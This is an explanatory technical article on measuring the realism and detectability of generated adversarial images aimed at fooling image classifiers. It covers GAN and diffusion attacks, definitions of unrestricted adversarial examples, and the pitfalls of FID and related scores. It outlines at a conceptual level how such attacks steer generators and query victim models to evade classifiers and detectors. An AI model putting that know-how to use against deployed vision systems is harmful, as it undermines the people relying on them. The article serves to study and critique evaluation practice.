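# How the realism and detectability of generated adversarial images are measured

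## What generated adversarial images are and what there is to measure

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "green lizard". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled photographs. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier return a wrong label, and the classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

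To make a generated adversarial image, an attacker uses a generative model, which draws pictures from a class label or a text prompt, to produce an image that people recognise but the classifier gets wrong. This method is newer than adding faint noise to a photograph, and it sets no limit on how much the pixels may change. Anyone who proposes such an attack then has to show that the images look natural, and researchers have no agreed way of doing that.

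### Pixel limits

The older kind of adversarial image is made by adding noise to a photograph, under rules that the newer kind abandons. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the older kind to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who slightly changed the pixels of photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then gave a different label to a picture that typically looked the same to a person. Well over fifty later papers on defences used much the same setup. The attacker receives a photograph $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier's error $L(x+\delta, y)$ as large as possible while keeping the size of the change within a limit, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$.

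The size of the change is an $L_p$ norm, and the choice of $p$ determines which changes count as small. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes, and $L_\infty$ takes the largest change to any one pixel. $L_2$, also common, is straight-line distance. A typical $L_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

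This limit was used as a stand-in for imperceptibility, on the theory that nobody notices a small enough change. It also meant that the altered picture could keep the original's label without a human checking it, because the picture had barely changed.

The $L_p$ norm was never a very good stand-in for perception. People hardly notice when a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, for most images this is a large change in any $L_p$ norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the opposite case, in which removing a few important edges is a small change in the norm but alters what people see. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) also criticize norms as a measure of similarity in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Tuning $\epsilon$ doesn't help, because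 at any fixed distance from a photograph, some images look obviously different from it and others take a long time to tell apart from it.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) gives two reasons for attackers to move away from norm-limited noise: it is often visible anyway, and, more practically, existing defences increasingly stop it. Some of those defences come with a proof. For 94.2% of test images, one classifier of handwritten digits was guaranteed to keep the same label under any change of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) bypassed this guarantee by generating new digits, which it did not cover. They noted that this does not break the defence against the small changes it was designed to stop.

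Without the limit, though, the picture may no longer show the same thing or look natural, so the attacker needs separate evidence of both. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel freely can "fool" a dog classifier by replacing the dog with a cat, but the classifier is then right to answer "cat".

### How the generators work and how attackers steer them

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator scores whether an image came from the real collection or from the generator, and training pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones. In the variant that Song and colleagues used, the generator also takes a class label, and a helper classifier $c$ checks that the image matches it.

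Their attack leaves the trained generator alone and searches for a bad latent code. For an image $g(z, y_{\text{source}})$ that should show one class while the victim $f$ reports another, it minimises a sum of three terms (here without their weights):

- $-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, which is low when the victim is confident in the wrong label;
- a penalty on codes that stray from a random starting point, without which the search may land on the same image every time;
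- $-\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, which is low when the helper classifier still recognises the intended class.

Only another classifier therefore keeps the label from changing during the search. Song and colleagues only hypothesise that its mistakes are fairly independent of the attacked classifier's, and they had people label the resulting images.

Diffusion models instead learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a photograph over many steps, $x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I)$, until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by a label or prompt. Systems such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed encoding and decode the result into pixels.

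Those many steps give an attacker many places to push. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a nudge after each denoising step:

$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

The gradient is the direction in which the victim's confidence in the wrong label $y_a$ rises fastest, $s$ sets how hard to push in that direction, and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step. They also adjust the starting noise and run the process again. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on partly noisy images, so *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the victim classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image.

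*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) notes that attackers have largely moved from GANs to diffusion models because the latter produce better images. Dai and colleagues suggest the images are better because a diffusion attack can spread small changes over the whole generation process, whereas a GAN attack makes one strong change to a latent code unlike those the generator trained on.

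Both attacks described so far are from-scratch attacks, which generate a new image from a label or prompt. An editing attack starts from an existing photograph. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. The attack encodes the photograph and runs the denoising process backwards for five of its 20 steps, which makes the encoding partly noisy but still lets the model rebuild the picture. It then denoises the encoding. At each step, it sends decoded candidates to the victim, reads the class probabilities, and changes the encoding to make a wrong class more probable. It needs no access to the victim's internals, but uses up to 720 queries per image in the larger of two budgets. It sets a numerical limit on each change to the encoding, but not on how much the pixels of the final picture can change.

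One family of scores compares an adversarial image with the clean image, the original photograph. These scores can be used for editing attacks but not for from-scratch attacks, which have no original.

### Two definitions

Song and colleagues coined the 2018 definition that most later papers cite. Let $o$ be an oracle that gives the label a human would give, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the images it covers, which should be all those that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

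$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

or in words, any realistic image on which the classifier and the human disagree. This is very broad. It takes in the old noise-based examples, and also untouched photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong, which Collins and colleagues call natural adversarial samples.

The definition requires realism only through the set $\mathcal{O}$, so the requirement is easy to drop. Collins and colleagues restate the definition over all allowable inputs, so their formula no longer requires images to look natural, although their introduction still does. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) drops the requirement on purpose. It proposes a contest in which an attacker wins with any image that every human judge calls unambiguously a bird, or unambiguously a bicycle, and that the model confidently assigns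 to the other class. A clean drawing of a bicycle would presumably win if the model confidently classified it as a bird.

The definition from Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for running human studies of these images, is much narrower. It begins with an original image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the victim gets right, and an altered version $x'$ whose pixel changes have no norm limit. Three conditions follow:

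1. The label that people most often give $x'$ is the one they most often give $x$.
2. The victim gives $x'$ a different label.
3. People's average rating of how modified the altered images look is within a tolerance $\Delta$ of their average rating for originals.

Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ at 0.2 on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Their test of the third condition compares averages, so it evaluates an attack's images as a group and provides little information about any single image. It also measures realism relative to the source collection rather than photographic quality. ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of this work, contains old, low-resolution and badly lit pictures, so altered images with the same flaws can pass.

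For simplicity, Fazlija and colleagues exclude attacks that generate images from scratch, because their conditions require an original image. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* uses the term only for new inputs made from scratch, so the two recent papers apply the same name to sets of images that do not overlap. Both definitions require an image that a classifier gets wrong and people get right, and neither sets a numerical limit on pixel change.

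### Five properties that come apart

The claim that an adversarial image "looks natural" can mean several things. Label preservation means that people still assign the image to the intended class. Realism means that they take it for an ordinary photograph. Imperceptibility applies only to edits, and means that people rate the altered images as no more modified than clean ones, within a stated margin. An image may also resemble benign output, meaning images the same generator makes with no adversarial aim. Finally, it may escape detectors. Synthetic-image detectors flag images made by a generator, while adversarial-input detectors flag images built to fool a classifier.

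Fazlija and colleagues show a photograph of a green lizard that six different attacks each turned into an adversarial example. The version from DiffAttack, an editing attack built on a diffusion model, has unrealistically smooth textures. If viewers still call the animal a lizard, the image has kept its label and would meet Brown and colleagues' requirement. But it may not pass as a real photograph, and the edit would be obvious next to the original. The picture might still get a high automatic quality score if the score mainly penalizes noise. It could even pass as benign output if the generator smooths every photograph it processes, even without an attack, because the smoothness would then come from the generator.

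Dai and colleagues describe the opposite failure, "flipped-label" images, which GAN attacks are prone to produce. The attacker asks for an image of one class, but the generator draws the class that the victim model was supposed to report by mistake. The image may be perfectly realistic, but it is not an adversarial example because the victim has labelled it correctly.

Dai and colleagues care most about resemblance to benign output, meaning that nobody should be able to pick out the attacked images from among the generator's ordinary ones. Collins and colleagues give a reason to be wary of too close a resemblance. When an attacker simply adds the victim model's gradient to the diffusion process, the result often differs from the unattacked image by only a tiny perturbation, which makes it a traditional noise attack applied to a synthetic image.

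Which of these properties an attacker needs depends on the attack. In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter must preserve the content, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. In another, someone walking past both a face-recognition camera and a guard must look like an ordinary person, but the guard has no "original" for comparison. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker's change had to be indistinguishable from the starting point and found none, though they grant that a subtler attack may last longer or be easier to deny. By their account, imperceptibility, which is central to the SCOOTER definition, has the weakest security case of the human-judged properties.

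The table matches each property with methods that could in principle measure it. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images using features from a neural network called Inception, and a lower FID means the sets are closer. A full-reference score compares an image with its original, while a no-reference score uses only the image itself.

| Property | Point of comparison | Instruments that could measure it |
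| --- | --- | --- |
| Label preservation | The intended class | People naming what the image shows; more weakly, a second classifier |
| Realism | Ordinary photographs | People judging whether the image is a real photograph; FID against real photographs; no-reference scores |
| Imperceptibility of an edit | Clean images | People rating how modified altered and clean images look; full-reference scores |
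| Resemblance to benign output | The same generator's images without the attack | People trying to tell the two apart; FID between the two sets |
| Escape from detectors | The detector's threshold | Synthetic-image detectors; adversarial-input detectors |

### Attack success rate

Nearly every attack paper first reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted images that the victim classifier gets wrong. This rate measures none of the five. It is above zero even for untouched photographs. In tests by Collins and colleagues, nine classifiers got an average of 5.7% of clean images wrong.

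Papers also count success in different ways. Song and colleagues kept only digits that the victim got wrong, so by the plain definition they would score 100%. They instead report the share that people read as the intended digit, which was 88.8% against the stronger of two certified classifiers. Chen and colleagues report the victim's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Their best unguided attack left the victim with 12.1% accuracy on average.

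The choice of victim model matters even more. When Collins and colleagues ran DiffAttack against a standard ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 92.5% of images. The same images fooled a larger model, ViT-H, 28.4% of the time. Fazlija and colleagues ran DiffAttack on a different set of photographs against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, and got a success rate of 45%.

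A high success rate can also result from poor image quality. The highest average success rate that Collins and colleagues report, 73.2%, is for NatADiff images aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes, with ViT-H as the model guiding the attack. The diffusion model had difficulty producing these images and left visible artefacts, which Collins and colleagues say inflated the rate.

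## What attack papers report as evidence of realism

Fazlija and colleagues reviewed what earlier papers on unrestricted attacks offered as evidence that their images look natural. They cite three that don't check image quality, six that rely only on automatic metrics, and seven that asked people to judge the images.

These sixteen papers are examples rather than a census, so the numbers are weak evidence of proportions in the field. The human-rated group also omits at least one paper, *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), whose supplement includes a human-evaluation survey.

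Fazlija and colleagues conclude that none of the seven human studies adequately measures imperceptibility. This is a little harsh on some of the studies, which had a different aim. Song and colleagues mainly wanted to know which digit people saw, and Dai and colleagues asked people to spot digits that had turned into another class.

The metrics-only group includes three diffusion attacks that later papers use as baselines. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiffAttack. By this classification, the paper did not ask people whether they could perceive the change, although its title uses the word "imperceptible". *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces the attack of the same name, and *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Adversarial Content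 Attack (ACA).

### Arguments from how the attack works

Attack papers make part of their case for realism without measurement, and the ACA paper is the clearest example. ACA encodes a photograph into the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, changes that noise, and runs the model to get a new picture. Chen and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem with the condition that the finished image "is natural", but no step of the algorithm tests this condition. The algorithm only limits the change to the noise and penalises the squared pixel distance from the photograph, with weight 0.1. For the rest, they rely on the argument that Stable Diffusion was trained on millions of natural images, so a picture reached by a small step in its latent space should look natural too. They say the framework "inherently guarantees" photorealism.

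It is reasonable to expect this of a good generator, but it isn't guaranteed. Nor does it mean that the picture stays the same. In a 2026 comparison figure, Chen and colleagues, whose own attack queries the victim directly, show ACA adding a second aircraft to a photograph. Even if that aircraft were perfectly photorealistic, anyone with the original would notice it.

Dai and colleagues also argue from theory that their adversarial nudge leaves the normal generation process intact, because they derive it using Bayes' theorem. But their appendix shows that images come out noisy or with noisy textures when either of the two strength settings is 10. For ImageNet they used 0.7 and 0.5. The derivation relies on small steps but doesn't specify how small they must be.

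Song and colleagues also argue, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that when the victim classifier's output differs from the label the attacker asked for, the victim is more likely to be wrong than the generator. They also paid people to check. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later paper on GAN attacks, explains that this was necessary because the helper classifier in Song's method can accept an image that does not look realistic to people. Classifiers are known to give confident labels to patterns that people cannot recognise.

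### Which instruments the papers use

Besides FID, attack papers report several other metrics computed on sets of images. sFID is a variant of FID that keeps more spatial detail. The Inception Score is high when the Inception network labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. Precision is the share of generated images that are close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that are close to generated ones.

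Of the full-reference scores, PSNR measures pixel error, while SSIM, MS-SSIM and FSIM compare local structure. LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ-FR compare the features that a trained network extracts from an image and its reference. Of the no-reference scores, NIQE and BRISQUE measure how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and TReS is a trained quality predictor.

| Attack | New image or edit | Comparisons between sets | Full-reference scores | No-reference scores | People |
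| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAN attack, Song and colleagues, 2018 | New | None in the main text | None in the main text | None in the main text | Five workers labelled each image; a second test asked people to pick the synthetic image from a pair |
| Colour and texture attacks, Bhattad and colleagues, 2019 | Edit | None in the main text | Size of the change in $L_p$ norms | None in the main text | 598 workers, 200 images per attack |
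| AdvDiffuser, Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Either | FID | LPIPS, SSIM | None in the abstract | None, according to Fazlija and colleagues |
| AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023 | New | FID, sFID, Inception Score, precision, recall | LPIPS, SSIM | BRISQUE, TReS | 20 people, handwritten digits only |
| Query-based attack, Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Edit | FID | PSNR, SSIM, MS-SSIM, FSIM, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ-FR | NIQE, BRISQUE | None reported |

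The second row covers *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019). One of its attacks recolours parts of a photograph that could plausibly be several colours, such as an umbrella, and the other adds texture from a second image. Both make changes that are large in any $L_p$ norm, so the researchers couldn't use the norm as evidence of realism and relied on human judgements instead.

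Five papers are too few to establish a trend, but the first and last rows differ sharply. Song and colleagues report no automatic quality score and had people label 10,000 images for each of two certified classifiers. The 2026 paper reports ten automatic scores and no human judgement. Automatic scores are easy to run on every baseline and setting. Chen and colleagues compare dozens of configurations, which would have been expensive with human raters.

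More scores do not necessarily provide more independent evidence. LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ-FR all compare an image's deep features with those of the same original, so if one misses an edit, the others could miss it too. Dai and colleagues point out that the Inception Score depends on a classifier's confidence, and that an adversarial image may fool this classifier as well as the target model. The score can then fall because the attack transfers, even if the image looks fine.

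The paper's use of recall is harder to follow. The table marks higher recall as better, but the text describes a rise in recall as a symptom of flipped-label images, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether an increase is an improvement.

Dai and colleagues report both human judgements and automatic quality scores, but for different images. All the scores are for ImageNet images, while the 20 participants saw only handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, 50 from AdvDiff and 50 from the older GAN attack. Readers therefore can't check whether the scores match human judgements, and there is no human evidence about the ImageNet images that they call realistic.

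The table omits detectors because the papers by Song, Bhattad, Dai and the 2026 group report no tests of them. The papers do report attacks on defended classifiers, but those tests measure whether the classifier gives the right label, not whether a detector flags the image as adversarial. Bhattad and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both use feature squeezing, which simplifies an image, for example by reducing its colour depth. Its inventors proposed it as a way to detect adversarial examples, but both papers measure only how often the classifier still mislabels the squeezed image. Dai and colleagues write in their ethics statement that AdvDiff's images are hard to detect, even for human experts, although they tested neither detectors nor experts.

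### Choices that make results hard to compare

Two papers can report the same metric for the same attack but measure different things. DiffAttack has an FID of 20.5 in Dai and colleagues' paper and 65.4 in the 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues. Comparing these numbers directly would misleadingly suggest that the attack had become three times worse.

Most of this gap probably comes from the set-up. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on images generated by a diffusion model, whereas Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,000 photographs. The raw scores are close to useless without the baselines, which are 12.3 for unattacked diffusion images in the first paper and 57.8 for clean photographs in the second. DiffAttack scores about 8 points above the baseline in both. That match may be partly luck, because FID differences aren't directly comparable and the two baselines are different kinds of image.

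Some attack papers omit the baselines needed to interpret their realism scores. Dai and colleagues include benign output, generated without an attack, in their table of metrics that compare sets of images, but not in their table of BRISQUE and TReS scores. The second table shows that AdvDiff beats other attacks, but not whether it scores worse than the same generator without an attack. Chen and colleagues do better by reporting NIQE and BRISQUE for clean photographs, but they don't score a photograph that has been encoded and denoised in the same way without an attack. Without that score, readers can't separate the damage done by the attack from the damage done by the diffusion model.

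**Which images count.** AdvDiff's algorithm returns an image only if the victim gives the target label, which excludes failed attempts. Song and colleagues' test of certified classifiers also excluded them. The 2026 averages appear to include failed attempts, which can make a weak attack look good, because an attack that barely changes the picture gets excellent full-reference scores. The Latent-SimBA variant has the best value on all seven of these scores but also fails most often. With the smaller query budget and no extra guidance, it leaves the victims at 79.6% accuracy on average, against 89.4% on clean photographs.

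Averaging quality over only the successful images would fix part of this, but it still wouldn't give the share of images that both fool the victim and look right. In a section titled "True ASR" (true attack success rate), Dai and colleagues argue that some "successful" images should count as failures because they look bad, but they report average quality and never calculate the corrected rate. Song and colleagues' success rates do combine the victim's answers with people's judgments, but only their judgments of the image's label.

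Stronger attacks usually produce lower-quality images, so a fair comparison needs attacks of similar strength. For their paired test, Song and colleagues raised the noise limit of a traditional attack until its success rate roughly matched that of their own, then asked people to pick out the altered images. Dai and colleagues report two versions of AdvDiff. The version that aims for a chosen wrong label has the better FID, 16.2 against 22.8. The version that accepts any wrong label transfers better, succeeding 36.0% of the time, compared with 17.8%, against a ViT-B classifier it was not designed to fool. Quoting the first version's FID alongside the second version's success rate would be misleading, because neither version achieves both.

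LPIPS and SSIM compare an image with a reference, but AdvDiff generates images from scratch, so they have no original. Dai and colleagues report both scores without saying what they compared. The most likely reference is the image the generator makes from the same starting noise without the attack, in which case the scores would measure resemblance to benign output. NatADiff also generates from scratch, and Chen and colleagues say in a table note that they compared each image with a different image of the same class. NatADiff's poor scores on these metrics therefore don't indicate how realistic its images are.

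**Image counts, sizes and code.** Dai and colleagues don't say how many images they used to compute FID, which matters because small samples inflate FID. Chen and colleagues state both the number of photographs and the resolution, 224 by 224 pixels. Bhattad and colleagues used photographs from ten ImageNet classes chosen to be clearly different, while the ACA and 2026 papers use a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Dai and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvDiffuser for comparison, so the scores they report for it may partly reflect their code. The AdvDiffuser abstract gives its main quality results only relative to a rival attack (an LPIPS six times smaller, for example), so they can't be compared with absolute scores from other papers.

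Sample images are often the most persuasive evidence in an attack paper, and the easiest to choose favourably. Song and colleagues label theirs as random samples and put a red border around every image that people did not identify as the intended class, so readers can see the failures too. Chen and colleagues show twelve photographs across several attacks. They chose the surrogate model for the older attacks at random, but do not say how they chose the photographs. Dai and colleagues illustrate AdvDiff with images of mushrooms and the digit 0, and also do not say how they chose them. Nothing suggests that either group hid bad examples, but readers can't tell how typical the good ones are.

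## Distances between sets of images: FID and its relatives

A set distance reduces thousands of images to one number. The most common is FID, which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to evaluate GANs and which is now the standard score for image generators. They didn't design it for images built to fool a classifier, and FID itself relies on a classifier.

### How FID works

The calculation takes three steps, as Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*:

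1. Resize every image to 299 by 299 pixels and run it through Inception-V3, a classifier that learned to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Ignore the label it returns and take the output of the layer just before it, which is a list of 2,048 numbers called features.
2. For each set of images, compute the average of each feature, $\mu$, and the covariance, $\Sigma$. The covariance is a table of 2,048 by 2,048 entries that records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
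3. Treat each set as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with that average and covariance, and compute the Fréchet distance between the clouds:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second is zero when the two clouds have the same spread and shape.

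With only one feature, the covariance is an ordinary variance $\sigma^2$, and the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 across a set of photographs, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 across the generated images. Then FID is $(5-6)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$. Half comes from the difference in means, and half from the generated images being too alike. Because FID combines realism and variety in one number, the total doesn't show which one is lacking.

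Because FID assumes that scores follow a Gaussian distribution, it can also miss differences between the two sets of images. If half of the generated images score 3 and half score 7, their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, the same as for the photographs. FID is then exactly 0, although no generated image scores near 5, where most of the photographs would be if their scores followed a bell curve.

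FID is still popular because it is quick to compute and several early studies found that it agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of generated images. But the exact score also depends on details unrelated to the images. For one face generator, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 with the official TensorFlow copy of Inception and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy, which has different weights. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), the resizing functions in common software libraries also often add artefacts that change the score. A difference of a point or two between attack papers could therefore come from software alone.

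### Other scores from the same features

The Inception Score uses Inception's label probabilities instead of its features. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probabilities that Inception gives image $x$, and $p(y)$ for their average over the whole set. Then

$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right)\right)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If Inception gives every image the same probabilities, the score is 1. If it is certain about every image and its answers spread evenly over all 1,000 classes, the score is 1,000. Real photographs don't enter the formula at all. Neither do the intended labels, so confident wrong answers count as much as confident right ones.

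Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same 2,048 features as FID but does not assume they follow a Gaussian distribution. It measures the similarity of two images with features $a$ and $b$ as $k(a,b) = (a \cdot b / 2048 + 1)^3$. KID is the average similarity between pairs of real images, plus the average between pairs of generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. Because the formula is cubic, KID picks up differences in the mean, spread and skew of the features, while FID uses only the mean and spread. *Generative AI in Vision* (2024), a survey, describes KID as a variant of FID.

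Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. The usual version draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour (some papers use a different number). Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that produces the same realistic dog over and over has high precision and very low recall.

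### Why small samples inflate FID

FID estimates from small samples tend to be higher than the true value, which is the FID that unlimited images would give. Suppose we draw ten photographs at random from the source in the earlier example, whose single feature has average 5 and standard deviation 2. The true distance is 0 because the photographs come from that same source. But their average won't be exactly 5, and its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n = 4/10 = 0.4$. Both terms of the formula are squares, so an error in the standard deviation can't cancel the error in the average, and the expected FID is at least 0.4.

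The real calculation adds up such errors over 2,048 features and also requires estimating about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries. With 1,000 images, the estimated covariance shows no variation in more than half of the 2,048 independent directions.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give a more general argument. When a curved function $G$ is applied to an estimate with random error $\xi$, the errors average out to zero but their squares do not, and the curvature of $G$ turns those squares into a bias of roughly $K/N$ for $N$ generated images. The constant $K$ depends on the generator, so two generators can have different biases even if, as is commonly advised, the same number of images is used for both. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical designs and found that which one had the better FID depended on the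 sample size. The Inception Score has the opposite bias and comes out too low.

The effect is large at the sizes that attack papers use. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same face generator with different numbers of images:

| Real and generated images | FID |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 of each | 11.65 |
| 10,000 of each | 8.31 |
| 50,000 of each | 5.30 |

NatADiff's tables incidentally show how much FID and Inception Score can depend on the number of images. In the main experiment, Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images with random target classes and got an FID of 66.5 and an Inception Score of 26.0. In a side experiment on the wording of prompts, they made 150 images with the same listed settings and got 201.1 and 9.0. The attack was about equally successful both times, so the images probably weren't much worse. Another side experiment used only 50 images per setting. As they strengthened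 the guidance from a ResNet-50 classifier, FID rose from 233.5 to 319.0, which they took as a sign of falling diversity. That may be right, but at 50 images most of the score is probably bias from the small sample, and that bias can change with the setting.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) compared diffusion images with ImageNet photographs and found that FID clearly distinguished the two only above about 2,000 samples. NatADiff's main experiment is at that threshold, and attacks on the standard set of 1,000 photographs are below it.

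The standard KID estimate avoids the bias by leaving out pairs that match an image with itself. Suppose the goal is to estimate $\mu^2$, the square of a feature's true average. Squaring the sample average is the same as averaging every product $x_i x_j$, including each image's value multiplied by itself. Products from two different images average $\mu^2$, but self-pairs average $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so the result is too high by $\sigma^2/n$. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this excess in any score built from averages over pairs. The same method doesn't apply directly to FID because its formula contains a matrix square root. KID's drawback is its relatively high variance, which Chong and Forsyth think is the likely reason that few people adopted it.

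They correct FID by extrapolation instead. If the bias is $K/N$, doubling the number of images halves it, so $2 \times \text{FID}_{2N} - \text{FID}_N$ cancels it. For the face generator above, the two smaller samples give $2 \times 8.31 - 11.65 = 4.97$, close to the 5.14 that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured with 50,000 generated images and all available real images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, worked out how many images are needed to estimate FID if the features are Gaussian. With $d$ features and $n$ images, the bias of ordinary FID can be as large as a constant times $d^2/n$, so $n$ has to grow in proportion to $d^2$. Their best estimator in theory needs $n$ to grow only in proportion to $d$. It rewrites the square root in FID as a long sum and removes the bias from each term using separate batches of images, an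 idea related to KID's treatment of pairs. On ImageNet generators, it had the lowest average error with Inception features at 50,000 images. A simpler method, which extends the extrapolation above, did as well with 10,000 images as the original extrapolation did with 50,000. They didn't test real generators with fewer than 10,000 images, so it's unclear how much the new methods would help an attack paper with 1,000.

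### Attacked and unattacked generators

For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues scored each generator's images before and after the attack, and the table gives both sets of scores. The last column gives their separate measurement of how often each attack on a ResNet-50 classifier also fooled an Inception v3 classifier.

| Generator and attack | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall | Also fooled Inception v3 |
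| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGAN, latent-code attack | 41.9 → 52.8 | 26.7 → 12.5 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.57 | Not given |
| BigGAN, latent-code attack | 19.3 → 25.4 | 250.3 → 129.4 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.35 | 35.3% |
| Latent diffusion, AdvDiff | 12.3 → 16.2 | 385.5 → 343.8 | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 14.9% |
| Latent diffusion, AdvDiff with any wrong label | 12.3 → 22.8 | 385.5 → 220.8 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 42.7% |
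| Latent diffusion, DiffAttack | 12.3 → 20.5 | 385.5 → 264.3 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 43.9% |
| Latent diffusion, AdvDiffuser | 12.3 → 26.8 | 385.5 → 206.8 | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 20.0% |

SAGAN and BigGAN are two GANs, and the latent-code attack is the method of Song and colleagues from 2018.

Every attack makes FID worse. AdvDiff adds fewer points than the GAN attack on BigGAN (3.9 compared with 6.1), but in percentage terms both increases are just under a third. The two attacks differ much more on the Inception Score, which falls by 48% for BigGAN and about 11% for AdvDiff.

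AdvDiff's attacked images also have a lower FID than BigGAN's benign output, 16.2 against 19.3. When one attack looks better than another in a table of raw FIDs, much of the difference comes from a better generator.

Dai and colleagues say that GAN attacks lower precision because they produce poor images. This fits their results for BigGAN, but SAGAN's precision rose under attack even though its FID got worse and its Inception Score halved. Dai and colleagues average the results over five runs but give no spread, so it's hard to know how seriously to take a change of 0.08.

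This comparison also doesn't establish the main claim it is meant to support, that AdvDiff's images blend in with benign output. Both FIDs measure distance to real images, and two sets of images can be equally far from the real ones and still be far from each other. FID is a squared distance, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Given FIDs of 12.3 and 16.2 from the same photographs, the FID between the benign and attacked images could be anything from about 0.3 to about 57. Measuring that FID directly would have been easy and would have shown whether the attacked images blend in.

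### NatADiff's two reference sets

Collins and colleagues measured FID against two collections. One is the ImageNet validation set, which consists of ordinary photographs. The other is ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. NatADiff aims to imitate such natural mistakes, so a low distance to ImageNet-A would support it in a way that a low distance to ordinary photographs would not. These are the results for attacks built with a ResNet-50:

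| Images | Inception Score | FID to ImageNet validation | FID to ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolours a photograph) | 30.4 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| DiffAttack | 26.8 | 64.1 | 76.8 |
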